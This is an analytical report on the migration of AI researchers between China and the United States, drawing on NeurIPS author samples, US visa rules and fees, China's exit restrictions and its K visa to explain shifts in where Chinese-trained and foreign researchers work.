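Most NeurIPS authors are students or employees, not founders. A good job market affects students mainly through their expectations. A student who can count on a well-paid job in China has less need for an American doctorate. Extra doctoral places at Chinese universities could also explain part of the rise, though Ma and Yang don't include them among their two likely reasons.

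### Proclamation 10043

As their example of tighter visa rules, Ma and Yang link to Proclamation 10043, which Donald Trump signed on 29 May 2020 and Joe Biden left in place. It bars certain Chinese citizens from entering the United States on F or J visas, which students and exchange visitors use, for graduate study or research. The ban covers anyone who has ever studied, worked or done research at, or taken money from, an organisation in China that "implements or supports" the government's military-civil fusion strategy. The proclamation uses that term for China's efforts to acquire foreign technology and put it to military use.

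The proclamation exempts undergraduates, US permanent residents and spouses of American citizens. It also exempts people whose field would not contribute to the strategy, but machine learning is unlikely to qualify because it has obvious military uses.

The rule doesn't name any universities, and the American government hasn't published a list, so applicants have had to work out which ones are covered from refusals. The clearest cases are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities, including Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology, with long-standing ties to the armed forces. Graduates of some others, such as the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, have also reported refusals. Because past study counts, a student with a first degree from Beihang could still be refused after taking a master's at a university the rule doesn't cover.

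The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 2020. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from enrolment data that the proclamation could keep 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year out of American graduate programmes. Counts of refusals and revocations don't include people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

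By a rough calculation, the proclamation could plausibly explain a good part of the drop in the share of Chinese-trained researchers working in the United States, but probably not all of it. If they had been as likely to work there in 2025 as in 2022, about 1,600 more NeurIPS authors would have been in the country. At the Georgetown rate, the proclamation would have kept out 15,000 to 25,000 students from the five autumn intakes between 2020 and 2024. Between one in sixteen and one in ten of those students would need to have become NeurIPS authors in 2025 to account for the whole drop. That seems high for a group that also included chemists, physicists and aerospace engineers.

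The rule was in force before both counts, but it could still have contributed to a change between them because its effect builds up. It had affected two autumn intakes of graduate students by the submission deadline for the 2022 conference, and five by the 2025 deadline. A student it kept out in 2020 could have been finishing a doctorate in Beijing by 2025.

The wider climate probably deterred some graduates of universities that the rule doesn't cover, because a delayed visa or the fear of losing one can change a student's plans. More recent American measures, such as the cuts to research funding and the higher fee for H-1B work visas, came in 2025, too late to have had much effect on that year's figures.

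### People who never left and people who came back

According to City AM's figures, most of the Chinese-trained researchers who work in China never studied abroad. Without the same breakdown for 2022, it isn't possible to tell how much of the 12-point rise came from those who stayed and how much from returnees.

The two explanations apply to different people. A visa refusal affects someone who is about to leave China, but someone who returns after a doctorate at Stanford must have had a visa to study there. Better jobs in China can affect both.

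There is less reporting about people who never left China. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, much of China's AI elite developed after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, mostly inside the country's large technology companies and start-ups. DeepSeek's staff, most of whom trained in China, are the best-known example.

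Returnees get more attention, but the statistics on them are hard to apply to AI. China's education ministry counted 570,600 students who left in 2025 and 535,600 who came back, or 94 returns for every 100 departures. These figures, which ifeng reported, cover every subject and level, including students who took a one-year finance master's in London and never meant to stay.

*China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that 31 scientists returned to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned over the whole period, more than half of them from the United States. Returns were therefore rising long before DeepSeek or Proclamation 10043.

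Even so, returns on that scale would explain little of the recent growth in the number of AI researchers working in China. Three years at the 2022 rate would bring back about 4,200 scientists in all fields, only some of whom would work in AI. The number of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors working in China grew by about 7,500 between 2022 and 2025. Returns could have made a large difference only if they grew much faster in AI than in science as a whole, or if the Stanford count misses many young researchers who return to China straight after a doctorate.

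Sheehan and Zhuang's work is also evidence against a mass return of established researchers. They found that most of the top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still in the United States in 2025.

Individual cases from 2026 show why some people return to China. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes Ling Haibin, who left Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou, and Liang Jie, a computer-vision specialist who once worked at Microsoft. The newspaper reported that scientists who had moved complained of insufficient funding and few chances for Chinese academics to lead projects in the West. It chose the ten because their stories had appealed to readers, and most of them work outside AI. In *Reverse Brain Drain*, an article from the Cheung Kong Graduate School of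 Business in Beijing, Chen considers recruitment packages in China alongside American funding cuts and visa rules.

Other motives have little to do with policy. ifeng reported that one researcher who had studied at MIT and joined the Chinese AI company Zhipu said on a podcast that he returned to be with his wife. The article also cited a 2013 study in the Journal of Applied Psychology that found that entrepreneurs in the United States with non-native accents were less likely to get funding than similar entrepreneurs without them. Family ties and accents matter to individuals, but neither is likely to have changed enough in three years to move the retention rate by 12 points.

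### China's limits on leaving

Beijing has also made it harder for some AI specialists to go abroad. Since early 2026, officials have required leading staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before they travel, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg. On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the requirement now also covered the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking, even for short trips, and that Beijing planned to add more people.

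Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the Bloomberg story, pointed out that the measure stops short of a complete ban and that it is unclear whether every restricted employee's family faces the same rule. China had long applied similar controls to university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies, according to the Korean news site inews24. Their use in private technology companies is new.

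The regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 is a separate measure, though news reports often mention the two together. Premier Li Qiang signed it, and the government published it on 31 July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in English, lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving in three situations:

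- The authorities have detained the person for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts between six months and three years.
- The person broke the law while abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. The ban again lasts between six months and three years, counted from the person's return.
- The person has violated rules on export control or on the import and export of technology, in a way that may endanger the security of Chinese industry or technology. Article 4 sets no maximum length.

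The third provision is the most relevant to AI researchers. It has no time limit in either the translation or the Chinese text in 新华社's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026). Under Article 6, officials must give the person written reasons for a ban and explain how to challenge it, unless telling them might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher could learn of a ban only at the airport.

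The first seven articles, which cover these bans, don't mention AI and don't require company staff or their families to get approval in advance. In *841 号令深度解读* (2026), an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 宋 and 管 likewise conclude that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. China's immigration agency said that normal travel would not suffer, according to *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

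Others were less reassured. In *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Beijing resident described social media as full of warnings about the September date. The Associated Press's *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026) reports that the consultancy Trivium saw the rules as another sign that China is serious about stopping transfers of important technology.

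In March 2026, before the regulation existed, the authorities reportedly stopped the chief executive of Manus, a Chinese AI company that the American company Meta was buying, from leaving the country. According to CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese trade-control body, the regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis. CISTEC reads it as covering threats to national security in general, not only breaches of export rules. That is broader than the wording of the technology provision, which requires both a violation and a possible danger.

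These measures cannot explain the 2025 figures. Researchers submitted their NeurIPS papers in May 2025 for that December's conference. Bloomberg dates the approval requirement for private companies to early 2026, and the regulation took effect eight days before Ma and Yang published their results. Informal pressure began earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. But that advice was about travel, and it went to people who already worked in China and would have counted as retained anyway. The older controls on university researchers could have kept some people in the country, but there is no evidence that they tightened enough between 2022 and 2025 to produce the rise.

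The restrictions could raise or lower the number of top researchers that later editions of the study find working in China. They will stop some people from leaving. But Bloomberg suggested that they may force ambitious researchers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and moving abroad, so some may leave before they become important enough to restrict. Researchers already abroad may hesitate to return if they aren't sure they could leave again.

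Li, of the RSIS research school in Singapore, expected in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that elite researchers and founders would keep moving across borders while students and mid-career engineers became less mobile. But China's travel approvals apply first to the elite.

### Separating the causes

The share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in third countries gives a rough way to separate changes in China from changes in the United States. This method assumes that each country attracts researchers in proportion to its pull, meaning its appeal and openness, and that the pull of Britain, Singapore and the other third countries was the same in 2025 as in 2022. For every Chinese-trained researcher in a third country, 4.9 worked in China in 2022 and 6.8 in 2025, so China's pull grew by about 39%. The number in the United States fell from 2.7 to 2.1, so its pull weakened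 by about 23%.

China's stronger pull alone would have raised the retention rate from 56.6% to about 64.5%, and the weaker American pull alone would have raised it to about 61%. By this estimate, changes in China explain roughly two-thirds of the increase and changes in the United States explain the other third.

The estimate is fragile, though, because the 2022 sample included only about 170 Chinese-trained researchers in third countries. If their share had been 10% instead of 11.6%, a difference within normal sampling error, the result would reverse, and changes in the United States would explain two-thirds. The calculation supports the view that both countries changed, but it can't show which country's changes mattered more.

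If the United States is attracting fewer Chinese researchers, tighter visas may not be the reason. The Carnegie Endowment study found that the share of Indian researchers working in the United States also fell, and the visa restrictions in Proclamation 10043 don't apply to them. Something else must have caused that decline, and it may have affected Chinese researchers too. One possibility is more competition for doctoral places.

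Ma and Yang's records could test this much better, because they include the university where each researcher earned a first degree. Graduates of Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology faced the visa ban, while graduates of comparable universities without close military ties mostly did not. Both groups could take the same jobs in China. If the proclamation made a large difference, the share working in the United States should have fallen much further among the Beihang and Harbin graduates. If the share fell about equally in both groups, better jobs, more doctoral places or a general loss of interest in America would be more likely explanations.

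## Why does the US still lead among researchers who move abroad?

American universities take in many foreign graduates for doctorates, and most of them stay to work. So the United States still has far more foreign researchers than any other country, although China now has more researchers in total, according to figures from the 2025 sample reported by Herald Economy.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
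| Researchers working there | 3,514 | 4,174 |
| Inflow | 2,300 | 118 |
| Outflow | 155 | 1,847 |
| Net flow | +2,145 | −1,729 |

About 65% of the sampled researchers who work in the United States earned their first degree in another country (2,300 of 3,514). Chinese universities trained about 1,250 of them. Even excluding moves to and from China, about 1,050 researchers came to the United States and roughly 110 left.

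The United States is still the main destination for researchers who leave China. In 2025, 68% of Chinese-trained researchers working abroad were there, down from 73% in 2022. Over the same period, foreign researchers in the United States fell from roughly 29% to about 22% of all NeurIPS authors in the sample.

American AI research depended just as heavily on foreigners in 2019. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample from that year, 69% of researchers at US institutions had a first degree from outside the US. The small difference from 65% means little, because the sample included only about 400 people at US institutions and classified employers by the country of their headquarters.

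### How the Chinese share both rose and fell

Ma and Yang report that the share of researchers in the United States who earned their first degree in China rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Over the same period, the share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in the United States fell by more than 10 points. Both figures are based on the number of Chinese-trained researchers in the United States, but the first is a share of all researchers in the United States and the second is a share of all Chinese-trained researchers.

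| Share of all sampled researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Chinese-trained and working in the United States | 14.7% | 12.2% |
| B. Everyone working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| C. Everyone trained in China | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| **Resulting percentages** | | |
| Chinese-trained share of the US workforce (A ÷ B) | 32% | 36% |
| Share of Chinese-trained researchers working in the US (A ÷ C) | 32% | 21% |

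In 2022 the American workforce and the Chinese-trained group were almost equal in size, so both percentages came to 32%. Since then the American workforce has shrunk by about a quarter as a share of the conference, while the Chinese-trained group has grown by about a quarter.

Some press reports blurred the difference, including IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), which reported that "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States actually increased". Chinese graduates had become a third less likely to work in America, but a reader could easily conclude from this wording that they had become more likely to.

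The 4-point rise is weak evidence for Ma and Yang's view that the United States remains a magnet for Chinese talent. China's share of all graduates at the conference grew so much that its share of the American workforce could rise even as the United States attracted a smaller fraction of Chinese-trained researchers. If these researchers had been as likely to work in the United States in 2025 as in 2022, they would have made up about 45% of the workforce there instead of 36%.

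The rise also depends on Carnegie China's revised 2022 data. With MacroPolo's original figure of 38%, it would be a small fall. With either figure, American AI research now has about as many Chinese-trained researchers as American-trained ones. The 2025 sample has about 1,250 Chinese-trained and 1,214 American-trained researchers, a difference well within sampling error.

### The 30-to-1 ratio

For every American-origin researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio is based on where researchers currently work, not on how many moved.

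The 30-to-1 ratio compares Chinese researchers in the United States with American-origin researchers in China, so it leaves out most people who have moved from the United States to China. A Chinese graduate who takes a doctorate at Stanford and then goes home, for example, isn't of American origin. City AM's figures imply that roughly 600 of the Chinese-trained researchers in the sample studied abroad, in the United States or elsewhere, and now work in China, compared with only about 42 American-origin researchers. IANS misread the ratio as meaning that one person had moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States.

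Much of the imbalance comes from the number of researchers each country trains. China trained 4.3 times as many of the researchers in the sample as the United States did. About 21% of Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States, about 7 times the share of American-trained researchers who work in China (about 3%). As a result, about 30 Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States for every American-trained researcher who works in China.

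The apparent fall since 2022 may be chance. The ranges below are the author's own rough estimates and cover only random sampling error.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US sample | about 460 | about 1,250 |
| American-origin researchers in the China sample | about 10 | about 42 |
| Ratio | 46 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| Rough 95% range | 25 to 97 | 22 to 41 |

Even if the true ratio were the same in both years, random sampling would produce a fall at least this large about one time in eight. The ratio fell only because the share of American-trained researchers working in China appears to have doubled, from 1.6% to 3.1%, and the first figure represents only ten people. If that share had stayed at 1.6%, the ratio would have risen to about 57 to 1, because the number of Chinese-trained researchers grew so fast.

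### Following 100 researchers from 2019 to 2025

Ma and Yang compare two groups of authors at different conferences, so they can't tell how many individuals left the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time. They went back to the 675 researchers in the first Global AI Talent Tracker and picked out the 100 who had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution in 2019. In 2025 they looked up each person's current job in public sources such as LinkedIn and university websites.

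Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were at institutions in other countries. The departures amount to a loss of about 2.3% a year. The share who stayed is close to the long-term pattern, in which about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate remained. Because the sample is only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%.

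The Chinese researchers who stayed in the US did so through a difficult period. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays from 2018 onwards, then indictments of Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The pandemic then cut most flights between the two countries, and by late 2025 there were still fewer than 30% as many as before the pandemic.

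Only ten researchers returned to China, but they were influential. Two founded start-ups, two took senior roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

Sheehan and Zhuang counted an institution as American if it had its headquarters in the United States, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could count as having stayed at an American institution without living in America. KrASIA, republishing a Nikkei Asia article, reported that the 87 were "still in the US", which the data don't quite establish.

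The 100 researchers had also all published at NeurIPS by 2019, so their choices are weak evidence about students who graduated from Chinese universities later. The 2025 count is more useful for those students. If the Chinese-trained authors who were in the United States in 2022 had left at the same 2.3% a year, departures would have lowered the share working there from 31.8% to about 29.7%. The share in 2025 was 21.2%, so most of the fall must have come from newcomers to the conference.

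Only about 17% to 21% of those Chinese-trained newcomers worked in the United States. The lower figure assumes that every author from 2022 published again in 2025, and the higher figure assumes that none did. Sheehan and Zhuang had already suspected from the 2022 data that more talented Chinese researchers were staying in China instead of coming to the United States in the first place.

### What attracts researchers and keeps them

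MacroPolo found in 2020 that most foreign researchers at American companies and institutions had first come for graduate study. Top American computer science departments usually pay doctoral students a stipend and cover tuition for five or six years. During that time, many students intern at companies such as Google or Meta, so by graduation they often have American job offers and professional contacts. According to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, a 2022 MacroPolo study found that 80% of foreigners who earned doctorates in the United States stayed to work.

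The American inflow includes doctoral students who have not yet decided whether to stay. City AM reported that 30% of AI researchers in the West are students. If the same share applied to foreigners in the United States, about 700 of the 2,300 would still be students. The true number could well be higher, since so many foreigners come for graduate school. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stay and 30% return to China. That is one person's impression, but it would fit if younger researchers are more willing to leave than the 2019 group.

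Once they graduate, researchers can find good jobs at companies and universities. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for American companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms, and 40 are professors. The other six are still doctoral students or hold temporary research posts.

The leading companies pay the most. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta had hired Ruoming Pang, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University graduate who led a team at Apple, with a package worth more than $200 million over several years. Few researchers are paid anywhere near that much, and doctoral students live on stipends.

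American companies also have much better access to the most advanced chips, as Sheehan and Zhuang point out. Researchers who study large models need thousands of these chips to test their ideas. A Chinese student at Princeton told Nikkei about a rumour that staff at American companies' Beijing laboratories couldn't use the same cloud computing as their colleagues in the US. If that was true, the student said, it made more sense to join a Chinese company. The student was considering ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and thought it was possible to work at the frontier of AI in China too.

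Colleagues probably matter as well. According to ifeng, a leaked list showed that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, and The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. A Tsinghua graduate who joins one of these teams is likely to meet former classmates there. But neither Ma and Yang nor Sheehan and Zhuang measured how much colleagues, pay or computing power affected anyone's decision.

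Chinese companies compete for the same people. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, Ant Group, Kuaishou and others ran recruiting booths at the 2025 conference in San Diego. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist.

### Visa fees

American companies often hire foreign researchers on H-1B visas, which are for skilled jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree. Congress limits the number of new H-1B workers companies can hire each year, but universities are exempt.

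In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers entering from abroad. Judge Leo Sorokin struck it down in June 2026 after 20 states sued, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while the government appealed, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Won't Stay Decision Blocking $100K H-1B Visa Fee*.

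The administration then renewed the fee in September 2026, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026). On 30 September a California judge granted part of an injunction in a separate case brought by employers and workers. The government has appealed, and on 14 January 2027 the court will consider its request to pause the case, according to IANS's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026).

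The Department of Homeland Security has proposed a different fee of $103,265. Employers would pay it, on top of existing charges, for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit, including those for workers with advanced American degrees, according to USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026). It would apply wherever the worker is, according to EIG Law's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions*. A company would therefore owe it for a foreign student who had just finished a doctorate at Stanford, whereas the 2025 fee was aimed at people coming from abroad.

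The proposal would not affect universities or petitions to extend an existing H-1B, according to Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026). If the 87 researchers who stayed are typical, nearly half of established Chinese researchers work for employers that wouldn't have to pay. The largest AI companies could easily afford the fee for a researcher they badly wanted, but a start-up would find it much harder to pay for a new graduate. Some researchers can instead use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability.

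A second proposal would affect Optional Practical Training (OPT), the step before the H-1B. OPT lets foreign students work in their field after graduating, for up to three years if they studied science or engineering. In October 2026 the department proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first OPT application and $30,000 for an extension, ifeng reported. If both proposals took effect, a foreign graduate who went from OPT to an H-1B job at a company could cost the university and the employer more than $173,000 in total.

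The government has also tried to limit foreign students to fixed stays of no more than four years, which is shorter than most American doctorates. A federal court blocked that rule on 14 September 2026, before it took effect, and the case continues, according to ifeng.

 

### Research funding and new arrivals

Funding cuts could reduce the number of doctoral places because American professors often pay their students from federal grants. The Trump administration began dismantling parts of the federal grant process in 2025 and sought more political influence over which projects get money. Fanta Aw, who heads NAFSA, an association of international educators, said foreign students were worried about research money, ifeng reported. Aw said some students were choosing China and other countries instead of the US.

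The Institute of International Education, which surveys American universities about their foreign students, published new figures in November 2026. Nair (2026), in *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*, reported that new foreign enrolments fell 17.7% in 2025–26. Alonso (2026), in *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026*, reported further declines in autumn 2026. Most of the other figures below come from ifeng.

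| Change from a year earlier | 2025–26 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign students, including OPT | −3% | −9% |
| New foreign students | −18% | −15% |
| Foreign graduate students | −13% | −15% |
| People on OPT | +14% | −6% |

Together, the two declines would leave new enrolments about 30% lower than in 2024–25, and graduate numbers about 26% lower. These estimates are approximate because the autumn figures come from a preliminary survey of 809 institutions, according to UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). The institutions blamed visa and travel restrictions, costs and competition from other countries.

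These totals cover every subject, so they may exaggerate the effect on AI research. The number of foreign students in mathematics and computing fell by only 6.3% in 2025–26, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu, and the total number of Chinese students fell by about 4%. Also, many graduate students are paying for their own master's courses. A leading doctoral programme with far more good applicants than places can replace someone who doesn't come, as long as it still has the money and the replacement can get a visa.

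### When the changes could show up

The first H-1B fee and the fall in new enrolments could not have had much effect on the 2025 count, because papers were due in May, four months before the fee and before the autumn intake. Experts cited by IANS warned that the effects of visa restrictions and funding cuts may not yet show in the data, because many of the researchers had decided to study or work in America years earlier.

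The delay will be longer for established researchers than for newcomers. If established researchers kept leaving at 2.3% a year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about 30 years. But most of the 2025 authors were newcomers since 2022, and many of them were probably students. Someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2026 might publish a first NeurIPS paper in 2027 or 2028, so a smaller intake could begin to lower the American inflow within a few years.

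## Why does China attract so few foreign researchers?

Of the 4,174 sampled researchers working in China in 2025, only 118, or 2.8%, earned their first degree outside China. China's recruiters seem to aim mostly at Chinese graduates and people of Chinese descent, and other foreigners face obstacles that these groups largely avoid. Beijing introduced a new visa for young scientists in October 2025, too late to affect the count, and the visa was not yet in operation at the end of the year.

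### Who the 118 are

Some of the 118 may be Chinese citizens who went abroad at eighteen and later came home. The study also misses some foreigners, because a Pakistani student who takes a bachelor's degree in Beijing and stays for a doctorate counts as Chinese-trained. This group could grow. *'Study in China' brand gaining traction, attracting intl talent* (李, 2026) reports that China's education minister, Huai Jinpeng, said in July 2026 that the number of foreign students on Chinese campuses was rising rapidly. If the study treats Hong Kong as part of China, some of the 118 probably work at the city's English-speaking universities, which would leave fewer on the mainland.

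The table combines the study's published counts with its 30-to-1 ratio to estimate where each group works.

| Country of first degree | Researchers in the sample | Work in the United States | Work in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5,903 | about 1,250 | 4,056 |
| United States | 1,369 | 1,214 | about 42 |
| Any other country | 3,008 | about 1,050 | about 76 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because neither country is home for most graduates of Indian, Korean or European universities. About 35% of these graduates work in the United States and 2.5% in China, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Sampling error could change the number in China by about 17 people either way, but the ratio would still be above 11 to 1.

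The share was slightly higher in 2022, when about 3.3% of the researchers working in China had a foreign first degree. But that was fewer than 30 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across the whole conference, the number of foreign-trained authors in China probably tripled between 2022 and 2025, while the total number of authors there nearly quadrupled.

On 6 October 2026, Zeyi Yang wrote in the New York Times about China's difficulty in recruiting foreigners, and newspapers in Asia reprinted the article. IANS, summarising the coverage, reported that China had had limited success despite special visas, research grants and other incentives, but was increasingly successful at keeping its own graduates. The 118 support that contrast.

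### What China has offered

In a reform plan published in July 2024, the Communist Party promised more support for recruiting from overseas. It also said China would "explore avenues for establishing an immigration system for highly-skilled personnel", in a passage quoted by India's World. The wording suggests that China did not yet have such a system.

The main new offer to foreigners is the K visa. China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), created it in a decision of 7 August 2025 that took effect on 1 October. Applicants need at least a bachelor's degree (International Services Shanghai, *K visa launched to attract STEM talent*, 2025). The degree must be in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and come from a well-known university or research institute, in China or abroad. People who teach or do research at such institutions also qualify (沈, *制度型开放助推外国青年科技人才引进的价值与路径*, 2026).

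Applicants for the new visa don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer. The government's announcement, *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025), promised more entries, longer validity and longer stays than the 12 existing types of ordinary visa allow. It said holders could use the visa for academic and cultural exchanges, starting a company and business activities. It also mentioned an age requirement but didn't give the age.

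China's K visa does not let its holder take a job, although many commentators called it China's version of the American H-1B, which does. Holders would have to switch to an ordinary work visa for long-term employment, according to *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?* (Wilde, 2025), an article on a jobs site for foreigners in China. That makes the K visa closer to the schemes that let foreign graduates stay in Britain or Japan while they look for work. China announced the K visa five weeks before Donald Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee, so it wasn't a response to the fee.

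Applicants soon ran into practical problems. In November 2025, Domino Theory's *China's immigration policy is opening up in theory* reported that the visa offices of the Chinese consulates in Los Angeles and Tokyo advised people who hoped to get to China soon against applying for a K visa. A recruiter who asked at Shanghai's immigration office in October learned that it had received no detailed instructions. In late December, China's official visa application centres still did not list the visa, Wilde reported. The R visa, an earlier visa for highly skilled foreigners, was announced in 2013 but had no workable procedures until 2017.

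The National Natural Science Foundation of China runs a separate research fund for outstanding young scientists from overseas. It pays them 1 million to 3 million yuan (about $150,000 to $450,000) over three years if they take a full-time post in China. Foreigners can apply, but the scheme mostly brings back Chinese researchers. Independence can matter more to young scientists than the size of the grant. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reported that scientists chosen for an earlier programme, the Young Thousand Talents, returned because China gave them a laboratory, a team and funding sooner than they would have got them abroad.

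Cities and development zones recruit too, and some publish results. The Lingang zone in Shanghai put its visa, work-permit, housing and start-up services for foreigners in one place. It issued 306 work permits to foreigners in 2024, according to 沈, who presents this as a success. Those permits cover every occupation in the zone, so the number for AI workers must be much smaller. Lingang also reported that more than half of its high-level recruits were foreign or had an overseas background. Like many Chinese recruitment statistics, this figure includes Chinese citizens who studied abroad, so it doesn't measure how many foreigners came.

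American policy may have helped China's recruiters more than any of these schemes. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, told CNN in a report carried by the television station KEYT that Chinese universities saw the changes in the United States as "a gift from Trump". He expected new and better-funded research programmes across China. But he was describing the universities' hopes, and he was referring to recruits of every nationality, including Chinese researchers coming home.

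The 2025 sample could capture very little of the K visa's effect, because papers were due almost five months before the visa came into force. A foreigner who moved to China because of the visa could be counted there only if they already had a paper at the conference, moved within months, and updated an online profile before Ma and Yang collected the data.

### What puts foreigners off

The study has no data on motives. An obstacle is a more plausible explanation if it affects foreigners more than Chinese graduates, since 69% of those graduates work in China.

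Lower top salaries, American limits on chip exports and blocked websites can't be the main reason why so many Chinese researchers but so few foreign ones work in China, because they affect both groups. Chinese censors block Google Scholar and many other foreign sites, so researchers there need a VPN or a connection arranged by their employer to reach them. These obstacles could be enough to deter someone with no ties to China, but thousands of Chinese researchers accept them, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told KrASIA that China now has "lots of opportunities to work at the forefront of AI".

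Language separates the groups much more clearly. NeurIPS papers are in English, so a foreigner could do much of the research without Chinese, but grant forms, staff meetings, leases and a child's school are harder. According to 李, Huai said that 92 countries now teach Chinese in their national education systems. A few years of school lessons rarely prepare anyone to work in the language, though. Still, language can't be the only obstacle. Many people who grew up in Chinese-speaking families abroad and took their first degree there could manage in Beijing, and the 118 already include any who work in China.

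Foreign researchers also have little assurance that they can settle in China. The K visa doesn't lead directly to permanent residence, which China has granted sparingly. It approved 1,576 people in 2016, more than double the number in 2015. In February 2020 the justice ministry proposed opening permanent residence to more foreigners, then promised to revise the plan after an angry reaction online. Huxiu listed what a thirty-year-old researcher wants to know before moving: when a laboratory will be available, whether funding and visas are secure, whether a partner can find work, and what happens if the move fails. Chinese returnees don't need a visa and often have family nearby.

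The K visa provoked a similar reaction. Domino Theory, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that a hashtag about the visa had more than 60 million views on the social network Weibo by 30 September 2025, the day before the visa took effect. Young people feared more competition in an already crowded job market, and some of the hostility targeted Indians. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, replied that China had too few foreigners.

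This hostility came too late to explain the 2025 figures, but it may affect later ones by deterring applicants and slowing the visa. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Domino Theory that the government was being careful to protect jobs for engineers trained in China.

Politics also makes moving to China riskier. Visa restrictions, export controls, security reviews and travel checks have made it harder for researchers to decide where to live and work, according to *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*. An American who joins a Chinese laboratory may find it hard to return to work that involves government money or sensitive technology. Researchers from countries with less tense relations with Beijing should face less of this risk. Yet only about 76 people in the sample worked in China and had a first degree from outside China and the United States, so tension with Washington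 can't be the whole explanation.

China may also have few foreign researchers because its recruiters aren't mainly looking for them. KrASIA said the Chinese companies with booths at the 2025 conference were looking for returnees. Wang thought the K visa was meant for people of Chinese descent in the United States and Europe, and expected the first recipient to be "someone China-related" with a strong research record in the West. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura Consulting called the visa "a highly calculated move rather than an open invitation". The published rules don't mention ancestry, but these analysts' interpretations fit the recruitment figures, which often count returning Chinese and foreigners together.

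China also lacks a large intake of foreign doctoral students who go on to work in its leading AI laboratories. Most foreign researchers in the United States came through doctoral study, and a visa for people who already have degrees doesn't create that route in China.

### Well-known scientists who moved

Several prominent scientists have moved to China since the start of 2025. Omar Yaghi, an American chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 2025, joined Tsinghua University in 2026 to lead a research centre that uses AI, according to the South China Morning Post. Charles Lieber, a former Harvard chemist, joined Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025. A US jury had convicted Lieber in 2021 of lying to the authorities about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme.

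Most of the others were going home. The newspaper's ten examples include Zhang Kai, a biologist at Yale, and Dai Liang, an astrophysicist who took a post in Shanghai. Jiang Jianfeng, a chip scientist, left MIT for Peking University and was supervising doctoral students 18 months after finishing a doctorate, a step that takes most academics eight to ten years. Jiang's case shows how quickly China can give a young scientist independence, but Jiang also called returning home a "natural choice", and foreign researchers don't have that reason to move there.

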